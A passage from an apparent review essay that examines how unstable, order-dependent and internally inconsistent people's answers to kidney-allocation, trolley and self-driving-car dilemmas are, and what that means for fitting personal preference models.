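The group sizes do not measure how common instability is, because a median split puts about half of any sample on each side. The model stability scores are sums over pairs of consecutive sessions, so someone who attended three sessions has two terms and someone who attended five has four. Unless the team adjusted for this, people who dropped out early would tend to be placed in the groups with unstable models.

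Among the 196 people with stable answers, the most important feature gained influence over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and relied on one feature to save effort, or may have worked out through practice what they cared about. Another possibility is that people made fewer stray choices as they got used to the task. Minor features would then have less influence in the fitted models, and entropy would fall, even if nobody's values had changed.

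Timing could help distinguish these interpretations. Tiredness should build up during a 22-minute session and wear off before the next one, about two days later, whereas a view that someone has worked out should carry over. A single entropy figure for each session is not enough to tell the two apart.

Fifty-five people had unstable answers but stable models. This can happen when many features matter about equally to someone. The features then often favor different patients, so the repeated dilemmas become close calls, and a passing thought can change the answer. Two models of this person may still agree on most random pairs, where one patient has a clear advantage.

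The rule may also have a form that a weighted sum cannot represent. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a method for learning how people process each feature on its own before they compare the patients. On kidney dilemmas, it predicted choices at least as well as other kinds of model. Suppose someone cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum has to approximate this with a fixed weight per dependent, and the best approximation depends on which patients appear in a session. The fitted weights can therefore change between sessions even if the person's rule stays the same.

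For the 153 people with unstable answers and unstable models, Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and "model shift", which measures how much the influence of each feature has changed. But model shift is a running total of squared changes, so it can never fall and would rise over the sessions for anyone whose fitted model varied at all. This group differs from the others in how much its total grew, and a person with fixed values and very noisy answers would also produce a large total. The team notes that these people may simply be more erratic.

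People in this group also responded faster than those with unstable answers and stable models, which the team takes as a sign of shorter deliberation. Haste may therefore explain some of this group's instability, although slower answers are generally less stable. The evidence is thin because each response time was rescaled relative to the same person's fastest and slowest answers, so we can't tell from these times who took fewer seconds.

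### Reasoned changes of mind

None of these measurements shows whether people had a reason for changing their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for reasons in the third round of their trolley study, which had usable answers from 241 people. They expected that if people had changed their minds through reflection or discussion, the new judgments would last, reflective people would change more often, and people would be able to report the change.

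The new judgments mostly did not last. People who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two rounds had almost five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third, compared with people who had not reversed it before. This held even after the analysis allowed for some people and some dilemmas being more changeable than others. Close calls would produce this pattern, because someone near the middle of the scale can cross the midpoint repeatedly, whereas someone persuaded by an argument should usually stay on the new side.

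Reflective people did not clearly change their answers more often either. The participants completed three tests of thinking style: a questionnaire on openness to evidence against one's own views, another on enjoyment of hard thinking, and a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. None of the scores predicted whether people would change their ratings, but people who enjoyed hard thinking reversed slightly more often, and people who did well on the puzzles slightly less often. The questionnaire on hard thinking was unreliable in this sample, since answers to its five questions were only weakly correlated with one another.

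The researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with anyone, and whether doing so had changed their minds. Nearly half had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma, but only 16% reported a change of mind. This 16% accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their answers hardly more often than everyone else. Some of them had not changed any ratings.

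Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasoned changes of mind explain only a small part of the instability. The three results agree, but the self-reports are weak evidence because people often misjudge what influenced them. Participants were also asked only for a yes or no, so their answers did not reveal their reasons. A stronger test would be to give some participants arguments against their judgments between rounds and check whether they changed their judgments more often than the others.

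The same study offers little evidence that answers changed simply because people became more confident. Greater confidence should push ratings towards the ends of the scale, but among ratings that changed and stayed on the same side of the midpoint, only 45% became more extreme. Greater confidence also can't explain why someone would switch sides.

Passing influences such as mood, tiredness, alcohol or a bad smell in the room could also change people's answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention all of these but recorded none of them, and earlier experiments on their effects have had conflicting results. Some of the changes may also be an artefact of the task, because people may not take an invented dilemma seriously enough to answer as they would in real life.

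### What people say as they decide

Surveys record what people choose but not how they reached the choice. To study how people decide, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. The first pair forced a trade-off between two features that the participant considered important. The other two came from dilemmas on which many people had changed their answers in the earlier kidney study.

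Few participants weighed every feature. Many ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, and half treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight per unit cannot capture, such as by using a cut-off. One participant saw no point in distinguishing between one dependent and two, because losing a parent would be terrible in either case. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other ways.

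People resolved the hard cases in two main ways. Eight participants decided at least one of them on a single prominent feature. In the third pair, one participant who felt undecided chose the patient who would gain more years of life, while another, who felt that the pros and cons cancelled out, chose the other patient, who had waited longer. Four other participants gave each patient points. One of them counted three advantages for Patient A and two for Patient B.

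Shortcuts like these could make answers unstable. If the pros and cons seem to cancel out, the choice depends on which feature the person uses to break the tie, and they may use a different one next time. A slight change in which differences they consider too small to matter could also add or remove a feature from the comparison. In a fitted model, this would look like a shift in weights, although the person might describe their values the same way on both days. When the interviewers showed participants five possible strategies, many said that weighing the features came closest to what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

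Six of the 20 expressed doubt about their decisions. One chose Patient A in the third pair and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Four wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their answer. A survey respondent who lacks that information has to guess. Someone who imagines a patient's dependents as toddlers one day and teenagers another might reasonably give different answers to the same question.

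Four participants revised an opinion during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two changed their minds about whether dependents should count. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues see these changes as people learning what they think while they decide.

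Participants gave reasons for these revisions, unlike most of the changes in the trolley study. The setting may explain the difference, because an interviewer who keeps asking why prompts people to reconsider in a way that a survey does not. But each participant judged each pair only once, so the interviews cannot show whether the revised opinions lasted. They also cannot show whether the people who used shortcuts and expressed doubt would have been the ones to change their answers a week later.

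## Does the order of the dilemmas change the answers?

Some answers change because of the survey rather than the respondent, for example when earlier dilemmas influence later answers. The kidney retests could not separate these order effects from ordinary wavering, because each repeated dilemma came back among different, mostly random pairs of patients.

Researchers isolate order effects by giving two groups the same dilemmas in different orders. Most of these experiments pair two trolley dilemmas, Switch and Push. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people towards one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. When people judge only one of the two, most approve of diverting the trolley and most reject pushing.

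### Pushing before switching

People judge Switch more harshly if they have just judged Push. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues (2008), 94% of participants found diverting the trolley acceptable when Switch came first, but only 78% did when it came after Push. Order barely affected judgments of Push itself, which 46% accepted in one order and 48% in the other.

*Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reanalysed data from Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) and found the same one-sided pattern. In one of the 1996 experiments, 59 people rated their agreement with each action from −5 to +5. The average rating for Switch was 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which saving five people means killing a healthy one. Ratings of the medical cases were almost the same in both orders. Order accounted for about 7% of the variation in Switch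 ratings, and 13% in a second experiment where all three cases involved trolleys.

Because this pattern came from rereading old results, the team tested it on 50 new participants at the University of Göttingen. Each participant judged Push, Switch and three intermediate cases that led from one to the other in small steps. In all five dilemmas, one death would save three people. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act. Half started with Push and half with Switch. A separate group of 100 students judged one dilemma each.

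| Average rating | Push | Second case | Third case | Fourth case | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 1.95 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Series starting with Switch | 2.16 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.08 |
| Series starting with Push | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

The order reversed the majority view of Switch. Diverting the train was approved by 68% of the people who judged Switch first and 32% of those who judged it last. This happened because people moved from approval to disapproval more often than the reverse. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three then approved of Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 then disapproved of Push.

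Wiegmann and colleagues attribute the unusually large effect to the small steps, which made it hard for people to see any case as fundamentally different from the one before. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group that went directly from Push to Switch. With 25 people in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

### Trained philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases influences philosophers too, which suggests that the effect doesn't occur only because the cases are new to people. Among philosophers, 54% rated pushing and switching as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. Among people outside universities, the figures were 53% and 68%.

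A follow-up study tested philosophers under conditions where expertise was more likely to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and one of two harsher cases: Push, or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. They rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

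Switch's average rating moved from slightly good (3.2) when it came first to slightly bad (4.2) when it came second. Push moved in the opposite direction, from 5.5 to 5.2. This larger study did detect an effect of Switch on Push, but it was only about a third as strong as the effect of Push on Switch.

The order of the dilemmas affected philosophers about as much as it affected other participants. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long to answer, but order influenced them just as much. Order also influenced philosophers who considered themselves experts on these cases and those who said they already had a stable opinion. Whether people say they have a settled view is therefore a poor guide to whether order will influence their answers, although comparisons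 among subgroups of philosophers were less precise than those between philosophers and others.

The evidence is less clear on whether order also affects which general principles people endorse. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, which would make Push worse than Switch. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46% after seeing Push first. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no sign of the earlier effect.

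### Why the influence is lopsided

Approving of Switch rarely leads people to approve of Push, so a wish to be consistent doesn't easily explain why rejecting Push can lead them to reject Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain this asymmetry by what causes what in each story.

In Switch, diverting the trolley saves the people on the main track and, as a separate result, kills the person on the side track. A respondent can focus on either result. In Push, the death is the means of saving the others, so nobody can think through the rescue without also thinking about the killing. A respondent who sees Push first is already thinking about killing and can see Switch in the same way, while one who sees Switch first is thinking about rescue but cannot see pushing as only a rescue.

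Emotion may also contribute to order effects. Lanteri and colleagues suggested that Push triggers a strong emotional reaction that keeps judgments of Push stable and carries over to Switch. But *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* reports order effects without emotional engagement, so emotion cannot be the whole explanation. It also reports effects that are equally strong in both directions, which the causal account does not yet explain.

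If the causal account is right, answers to self-driving car dilemmas may be fairly easy to influence, because the people a car hits usually die as a side effect of saving the others, as in Switch.

An earlier case can also push the next answer away from it. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, most of them laypeople. In the first, participants acting as judges decided whether a patient who wanted to die could lawfully do so on hospital premises, so that the patient's organs could save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% granted the request if they saw that case first, and 39% if they saw it after a case about a patient with depression. This is the familiar pattern, and the order again changed which answer most participants gave.

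The second study concerned starving sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. In one case the captain lost a draw that everyone had agreed to, and in the other two officers secretly chose the apprentice. When the apprentice case came first, participants rated the reasonableness of the killers' legal defence at 52 out of 100, but when it followed the more acceptable captain case, they rated it at 36. Convictions rose from 71% to 82%, though not quite statistically significantly. Researchers therefore cannot correct for order by assuming that each answer moves towards the previous one.

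### What group averages hide

Experiments that show two groups the dilemmas in different orders measure how far order shifts the average answer, but not how many people it affects. If one person becomes harsher after seeing Push and another becomes more lenient, the changes cancel out. The gap between the groups is therefore the minimum share of people whose answer depends on order. The maximum comes from assuming that as few people as possible would give the same answer in both orders.

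| Case | Approval in the two orders | Fewest people affected | Most people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, Lanteri and colleagues | 46% and 48% | 2% | 94% |
| Switch, Lanteri and colleagues | 94% and 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Switch, Wiegmann and colleagues | 68% and 32% | 36% | 100% |

The true figures are probably nowhere near the highest maximums, but the range for Push shows how little a stable average proves.

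Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that all earlier work on framing effects, which include order effects, compared groups and so cannot accurately show how widespread the effects are. They tested four kinds of framing effect within the same people and conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

People change their answers even when the survey stays the same, as they did in the trolley retest. A study that tests the same people in both orders, in separate sessions, would therefore need a comparison group that sees the same order twice. Only changes in answers beyond that group's rate could count as order effects.

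### Practice and fatigue

A question's position can affect the answer even if the content of the earlier dilemmas does not. People may need a few questions to understand the task, and may lose concentration after many. In pilot tests of a kidney survey, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) found that people decided much faster after the first three pairs. The researchers took this to mean that participants needed about three decisions to get used to the task. They expected participants' attention to last for 20 to 30 pairs.

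If crash dilemmas take as long to get used to, almost a quarter of the answers in a 13-dilemma Moral Machine session come from people still learning the task. The kidney retests had 60 dilemmas per session, so at least half the answers came after the point where Chan and colleagues expected attention to fade.

Researchers can't tell practice from fatigue by response times alone, because people speed up both when they understand a task and when they stop trying. In the 2015 philosophers' study, the typical response time without the enforced delay fell from 49 seconds on the first trolley case to 34 on the second, probably too early for boredom to be the cause. In a longer survey, researchers could repeat a few dilemmas near the start, middle and end. The later answers should agree with one another more closely if practice is the cause, and less closely if it is fatigue.

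We can't tell from the trolley results how strongly one crash or kidney dilemma influences the next. Researchers choose pairs like Push and Switch because people react to them so differently. Two random pairs of patients will seldom provoke such opposite reactions, so order effects should be smaller. But kidney dilemmas all look alike, and Wiegmann and colleagues expect judgments to carry over more easily between similar cases.

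### What randomising the order repairs

Researchers usually guard against order effects by showing each respondent the dilemmas in a different random order. Chan and colleagues did this, and also randomised which patient appeared on the left. In a large sample, each dilemma then appears about equally often at the start and at the end, and about equally often after each of the others. This prevents fatigue or a harsh opening case from lowering approval in only one dilemma, so comparisons between dilemmas are fairer.

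Randomising the order of the dilemmas does not show how people would have answered one of them on its own. In the Göttingen experiment, 68% approved of Switch in one order and 32% in the other, so a survey that assigned the two orders at random would have found 50% approval. But when 20 students judged Switch alone, 85% approved. That group is small, but its answers suggest that an average over several orders can depend heavily on which other cases the survey includes.

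Randomizing the order of the dilemmas doesn't remove order effects from individual answers, because each person still sees only one order. Suppose someone judges a few crashes involving children and, still thinking about children, gives more weight to age in the next few dilemmas. The model fitted to their answers will overstate how much age usually matters to them. Averaging over many people may cancel such errors, but they remain in a model of one person, and researchers may mistake them for that person's values.

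Asking each person a single question would avoid the influence of earlier dilemmas, but one answer is not enough to fit a personal model. Repeating the survey in different orders is more useful, because averaging a person's answers across them reduces the influence of any one order.

### False feedback about a respondent's values

Respondents may also see things other than dilemmas before a question. Chan and colleagues tested whether showing participants a made-up assessment of their values would change their later choices about who should receive a kidney. Each choice was between a patient with more years to live and one with more dependents, and the team measured how often participants favoured the longer-living patient.

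In the first study, 91 people judged ten pairs of patients and then read that an AI model had found they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. This assessment was random. When they judged the same ten pairs again, their choices hardly changed. Chan and colleagues suspect that participants had already settled on a rule, which would have been easy because one patient in every pair had 20 years to live and no dependents.

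In the next two studies, with 322 and 369 people, participants answered questions that the assessment could plausibly have been based on, then received the assessment before making any kidney choices. In the third study, some participants read that the assessment came from a test made by "expert psychologists" instead of an AI.

| Assessment shown | Longer-living patient chosen, second study | Longer-living patient chosen, third study |
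|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: cares more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: cares more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: cares more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: cares more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

Only the psychologists' assessment about life expectancy had a clear effect, raising the share by 20 percentage points. The effect of the AI version was just short of statistical significance in the second study (p = 0.056) and further from it in the third (p = 0.15). No assessment about dependents made people clearly more likely to choose patients with dependents. The evidence that a false assessment from an AI changes moral choices is therefore weak. The evidence that the same message from human experts does so comes from one group of 74 people.

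Before the choices began, the second study also asked some participants whether they agreed with their assessment. Those who rejected the claim that they cared more about dependents favoured the longer-living patient 81% of the time, compared with 34% of the time for those who accepted it. A simpler explanation than defiance is that many participants already knew what they cared about and could tell when the assessment was wrong, though it may have provoked some people to do the opposite.

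### When an earlier case is a good reason to think again

An order effect need not be a mistake. Someone who has just rejected Push may realise that diverting the trolley also kills a person who was in no danger, and so may judge Switch more harshly. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish this kind of learning from an arbitrary effect of order. They also argue that if any sensitivity to order made a judgment unreliable, we would have to distrust memory, testimony and perception too.

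The sailors' case fits this reply well. Reading about a fair draw makes people notice that the apprentice never had a say, which is a sensible reason to judge the officers more harshly. The lopsided influence between Push and Switch also fits, if Push reveals something about Switch that people had overlooked. However, *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that other attempts to make the relevant facts stand out did not have the same effect. If people were simply noticing those facts, these attempts should have worked too.

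This reply explains the philosophers' answers less well, because most of them already knew the trolley problem and a short description of Push should have taught them little about Switch. It explains responses to random feedback least well. A respondent may have reason to trust an expert's assessment, but an invented assessment contains no information about the patients or the respondent's values.

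If people learn from the earlier case, their views should converge once they have seen both cases, whichever came first. Most experiments can't test this because they record each answer before the next case appears. The Göttingen participants could not go back, so those who started with Switch had no chance to revise their approval after judging Push. Letting everyone revise their answers at the end would test this directly. The closest evidence comes from asking philosophers about the doctrine of double effect after both cases, but the results conflict, as views differed by order in 2012 but not in 2015.

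The order of the dilemmas may affect people's final verdicts more than their views about which considerations count. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021) discusses experiments in which Andow (2018) asked whether an innocent person's death counts against pushing, rather than whether pushing is wrong. The order of the cases made little or no difference to the answers. In some of these experiments, about a third of participants disagreed with such statements, so the stability was not just a result of everyone agreeing. Dabbagh suspected that some people had misread the statements as overall verdicts, and agreement rose to about 90% when the instructions ruled that out. A forced choice between two patients is supposed to measure how people trade considerations off, which may therefore be less stable than their views about which ones matter.

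## Do people contradict themselves when the same issue is put in another form?

Researchers can ask about the same trade-off in many ways, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, how right it would be to give it to each, or how many extra years of life would make up for one fewer dependent. The weights in a model fitted to pairwise comparisons are supposed to describe the person rather than the survey. The model therefore relies on procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference.

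Two questions are equivalent if every coherent set of values would give matching answers to both. Suppose someone deciding which of two patients gets a kidney says that two extra years of life exactly make up for one fewer dependent, but then rejects a patient who has one fewer dependent and would gain ten extra years. If more years always count in a patient's favour, these answers contradict each other. But someone who admires people who donate a kidney to a stranger, and keeps both of their own, has not contradicted themselves, because whether donating is admirable and whether to donate are different questions.

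As with order effects, comparing two groups who each saw a different wording shows only that the wording affects some people. To find out who contradicts themselves, researchers must ask the same people both questions.

### Approving of one car and buying another

The best-known apparent contradiction comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 US residents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

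In the third survey, people imagined riding in the car with someone else. On average, they rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, even when the other passenger was a relative. The same people then rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

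*Moral Decision Making*, a review, treats this result as inconsistency within the same people. Bonnefon and colleagues call it a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. For example, in an imaginary town, everyone owns a car and walks as often as everyone else, and each car has a one-in-a-million chance of having to choose between its owner and ten pedestrians. The table gives a resident's approximate risk of death, in chances per million.

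| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Resident's car protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

A resident is slightly safer in a protective car, whatever the neighbours buy. If everyone buys one, however, each resident's risk is 10 in a million instead of 1. A resident can therefore believe that cars should minimise deaths, hope that the neighbours buy such cars, and still buy a protective one without contradiction, though the choice may be selfish.

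The fourth survey supports this reading. Participants divided 100 points among algorithms according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for both morality and use in other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase.

People's views on regulation fit the social dilemma less well. A law requiring every car to minimise deaths would cut each resident's risk from 10 to 1, so even a selfish resident should welcome it. Yet in the fifth survey, average support for such a law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, although people rated the sacrifice as moral. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without regulation and 21 with it. People may distrust regulators, or think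 that a sacrifice can be admirable without being compulsory, and both views are coherent. But they may also have thought only about the crash described and not about the whole road system, in which case they were not reasoning about the social dilemma they faced.

### Later tests of the gap

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) suggested that the gap arises because the scenarios show only the passenger's point of view. Buyers may forget that they are pedestrians too.

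Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in three experiments with 300 people each, giving different groups different versions of a crash. One version told participants that they were the car's only passenger. Another said they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In two of the experiments, participants then divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course and kill the pedestrians. In the first, participants told they were the passenger allotted an average of £10,040 less to the swerving car than to the other, while those told they could be either allotted it £30,027 more. The second gave similar results.

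The researchers conclude that showing both sides removes the inconsistency. But the new wording also changes the question, because car buyers aren't normally among the pedestrians in front of their car. Someone who might be run over by the car they choose is in effect choosing a rule for everyone's cars. In the imaginary town, the choice is between a risk of 1 and a risk of 10, so even a selfish person would choose the car that minimises deaths. The result suggests that the original questions about morality and purchase were not equivalent.

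In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller gap when they put both questions to the same people, 186 in the UK and 346 in Japan. Participants could choose a car that saves the most lives, saves its occupants, saves pedestrians or decides at random. In the UK, 55% wanted all cars to save the most lives, and 46% would choose this for their own car. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 57% would choose this for their own. Answers to the two questions differed significantly in both countries, but each country's most popular setting was the same for both questions.

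Mentioning family had a much larger effect. The share of participants who would buy a car that saves its occupants rose from 23% to 57% in the UK and from 16% to 40% in Japan when they imagined that a young relative would often ride in it. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) offers a similar reading of the American surveys, in which people who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths. Concern for relatives may therefore explain much of the original gap.

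When Takaguchi and colleagues also asked participants to imagine that the young relative would often be a pedestrian, the share who would buy a car that saves pedestrians rose from 23% to 50% in the UK and from 57% to 74% in Japan. The rise is hard to explain as a calculation about the relative's safety, because the main danger to a pedestrian comes from other people's cars. Participants may have answered as if their setting would apply to every car, or imagining a relative on foot may have made them care more about all pedestrians.

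### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Who will ride in a car can reasonably affect whether someone would buy it, but it is harder to see why the right way to program a car should depend on whom the respondent imagines being. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer of a crash that would kill one person. Everyone then chose the outcome they believed the car should be programmed to produce.

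In the first study, with 609 people in the analysis, 32% of those in the passenger's role would sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 23% in the pedestrian's role and 31% of observers. This suggests that the role changes the answers of at least about 9% of people, but most people in every role would spare the pedestrian. The difference between passengers and pedestrians was statistically significant in the first four studies but not in the next two. Whether the car would hit the passenger or the pedestrian if it stayed on course had no clear effect.

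A time limit affected people's answers more than the role did. In the first study, 22% of people who had five seconds to answer would sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 37% of those who had thirty. But the team dropped slow answers from the hurried group and fast answers from the other, so the two groups may also have contained different kinds of people.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, varied the number of lives at stake. Across four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany, people in the passenger's role were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing. Yet most people in the passenger's role would sacrifice one passenger to save two or more pedestrians. In a fifth experiment, they used a questioning technique that hides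 individual answers and found no sign that people exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves.

Both teams gave each person only one role, so nobody could contradict themselves. People who judged the same crash from both sides might notice the conflict and answer more consistently.

### Moral preference reversals

Psychologists have found clearer contradictions by asking about the same two acts in different ways. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with a total of 719 people. They compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. People's judgment of which act was more moral could change depending on the task and on whether they saw the acts together or separately.

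*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster on the same research, describes an experiment with 97 people. One group chose which was more right, killing one person directly to save 100 or killing one person indirectly to save 5. On average, they chose the direct killing in 60% of the pairs. The other group did a matching task, in which one of the two numbers was missing and they filled in the number that would make the acts equally right.

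Suppose a participant writes that killing directly to save 20 people would be as right as killing indirectly to save 5. If saving more lives makes an act better, killing directly to save 100 must be better still, so this answer implies a preference for the direct killing. The matching answers implied this preference in 92% of the pairs. A person who writes 20 in the matching task but prefers the indirect killing when asked to choose is committed to the following ranking:

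direct, saving 100 > direct, saving 20 = indirect, saving 5 > direct, saving 100

This ranks the direct killing that saves 100 above itself, which no coherent set of values can do.

To test whether individuals contradict themselves in this way, the team gave 134 students both kinds of task about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating, so their answers must have conflicted in at least a third of the pairs. Ordinary wavering is unlikely to explain such a large shift in one direction. Reversals were somewhat more common among those who said they trusted their intuition (r = 0.24).

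However, the matching task may exaggerate the contradiction. Someone who believes that no number of lives could justify a violent killing cannot give a number that reflects that belief, and any number below 100 counts as favouring the direct killing. Having to think of a number may also draw attention to how many people are saved and away from how the victim dies.

Showing the acts together or apart also changed the ratings. In an experiment with 305 people, those who saw only one kind of act rated the indirect killing as more right than the direct one (1.32 versus 0.13). Those who saw both on the same page rated them almost equally (0.50 and 0.59), a statistically significant change. Here the preference for the indirect killing mostly disappeared rather than reversed. People may struggle to judge whether saving 5 people is a lot without a larger number for comparison, whereas a violent killing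 is shocking on its own.

Seeing two cases together can also change the principle that people apply. Barak Corren (2016) studied a pair of trolley-type problems that people usually judge differently, depending on whether the death is intended or incidental. When participants considered both problems together, they dropped this distinction and either approved of acting in both cases or rejected it in both.

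Similar reversals occur in medical questions. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) compared a more effective treatment with one that gives patients a better quality of life, in three studies with 500 people. Participants prioritized effectiveness more when matching than when choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than one after the other. *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?* (Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in judgments about how to punish negligence.

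If the same happens with kidney dilemmas, the weights will depend partly on which task the researchers choose. A pairwise comparison shows two patients side by side, so its weights may not match the judgments of a doctor who assesses one patient at a time. For the imaginary respondent whose weights are 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life, the fitted model implies that one dependent is worth five years. The same person might give quite a different number if asked directly how many years would make up for having one fewer dependent.

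### Equivalent cases that people rate differently

Researchers can also keep the task the same and vary details of the case that should not matter. In the largest experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, people used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. The two ratings differed in 62% of the pairs, though even a one-point difference counted. In the trolley retest, about half of the ratings changed even though the dilemmas were the same, so much of the 62% may be ordinary imprecision.

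When participants judged the cases again, they narrowed 63% of the mismatches, left 30% unchanged and widened 7%. Seeing both cases on one screen reduced the total mismatch by 38%, compared with 23% when the cases appeared separately. A third group also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. Their total mismatch fell by 48%, but the difference from 38% was not statistically significant.

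People did not correct many of their inconsistencies, including some they had acknowledged. They may not care much about being consistent. But someone who sees two cases side by side and still rates them differently may instead disagree with the researchers that the cases are equivalent.

### What people say matters and what their choices imply

People can also be asked directly which features matter to them. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the group with the steadiest answers gave feature ratings that differed most from their fitted models, but the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The 132 people who completed all five sessions also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in their own words. Neither the rankings nor the descriptions differed clearly between groups.

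Part of the mismatch may come from the rating scale, which ran from −3 to 3. The team ignored the signs and converted each person's ratings into shares of the total, then compared these with each feature's share of the influence in the fitted model. Suppose a participant decides almost entirely on years of life gained, but occasionally considers dependents and waiting time. The most lopsided ratings that still give all three features a nonzero rating are 3, 1 and 1, which give years of life a share of 60%. If the fitted model gives it 90%, the participant appears to lack self-knowledge, even though the scale did not allow the true answer.

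People may also remember best the hard cases, where a minor feature broke the tie, and so overstate how often they used that feature. Ranks avoid the problem with the scale and require only an order of importance, which people in the team's interviews could give. The Moral Machine let users respond to such mismatches by showing them the preferences inferred from their choices and offering sliders to correct those preferences.

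### Choices that go round in a circle

Someone could also contradict themselves when the form of the question stays the same, by choosing Patient A over B, B over C, and C over A. Priority scores cannot represent these intransitive choices, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C.

A simple rule can lead to circular choices. Suppose someone ignores small differences, as many people in the kidney interviews did. They give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, but if the waiting times differ by two years or less, they choose the patient who would gain more years of life.

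| | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2 | 14 |
| Patient B | 4 | 12 |
| Patient C | 6 | 10 |

This person prefers A to B and B to C, because the waiting times are close and the first patient in each pair would gain more years. But C has waited four years longer than A, so the person prefers C to A. Even if the person gave these answers every time, with a response stability of 100%, no set of priority scores would fit the answers.

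A single circle, such as choosing patient A over B, B over C and C over A, is weak evidence of a circular rule, because noise can also cause one. If three patients are exactly tied and each choice is a coin toss, two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, or 25%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices among patients with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would still be circular about 21% of the time. To separate a circular rule from noise, researchers would have to repeat all three comparisons and check whether the circle keeps recurring in the same direction.

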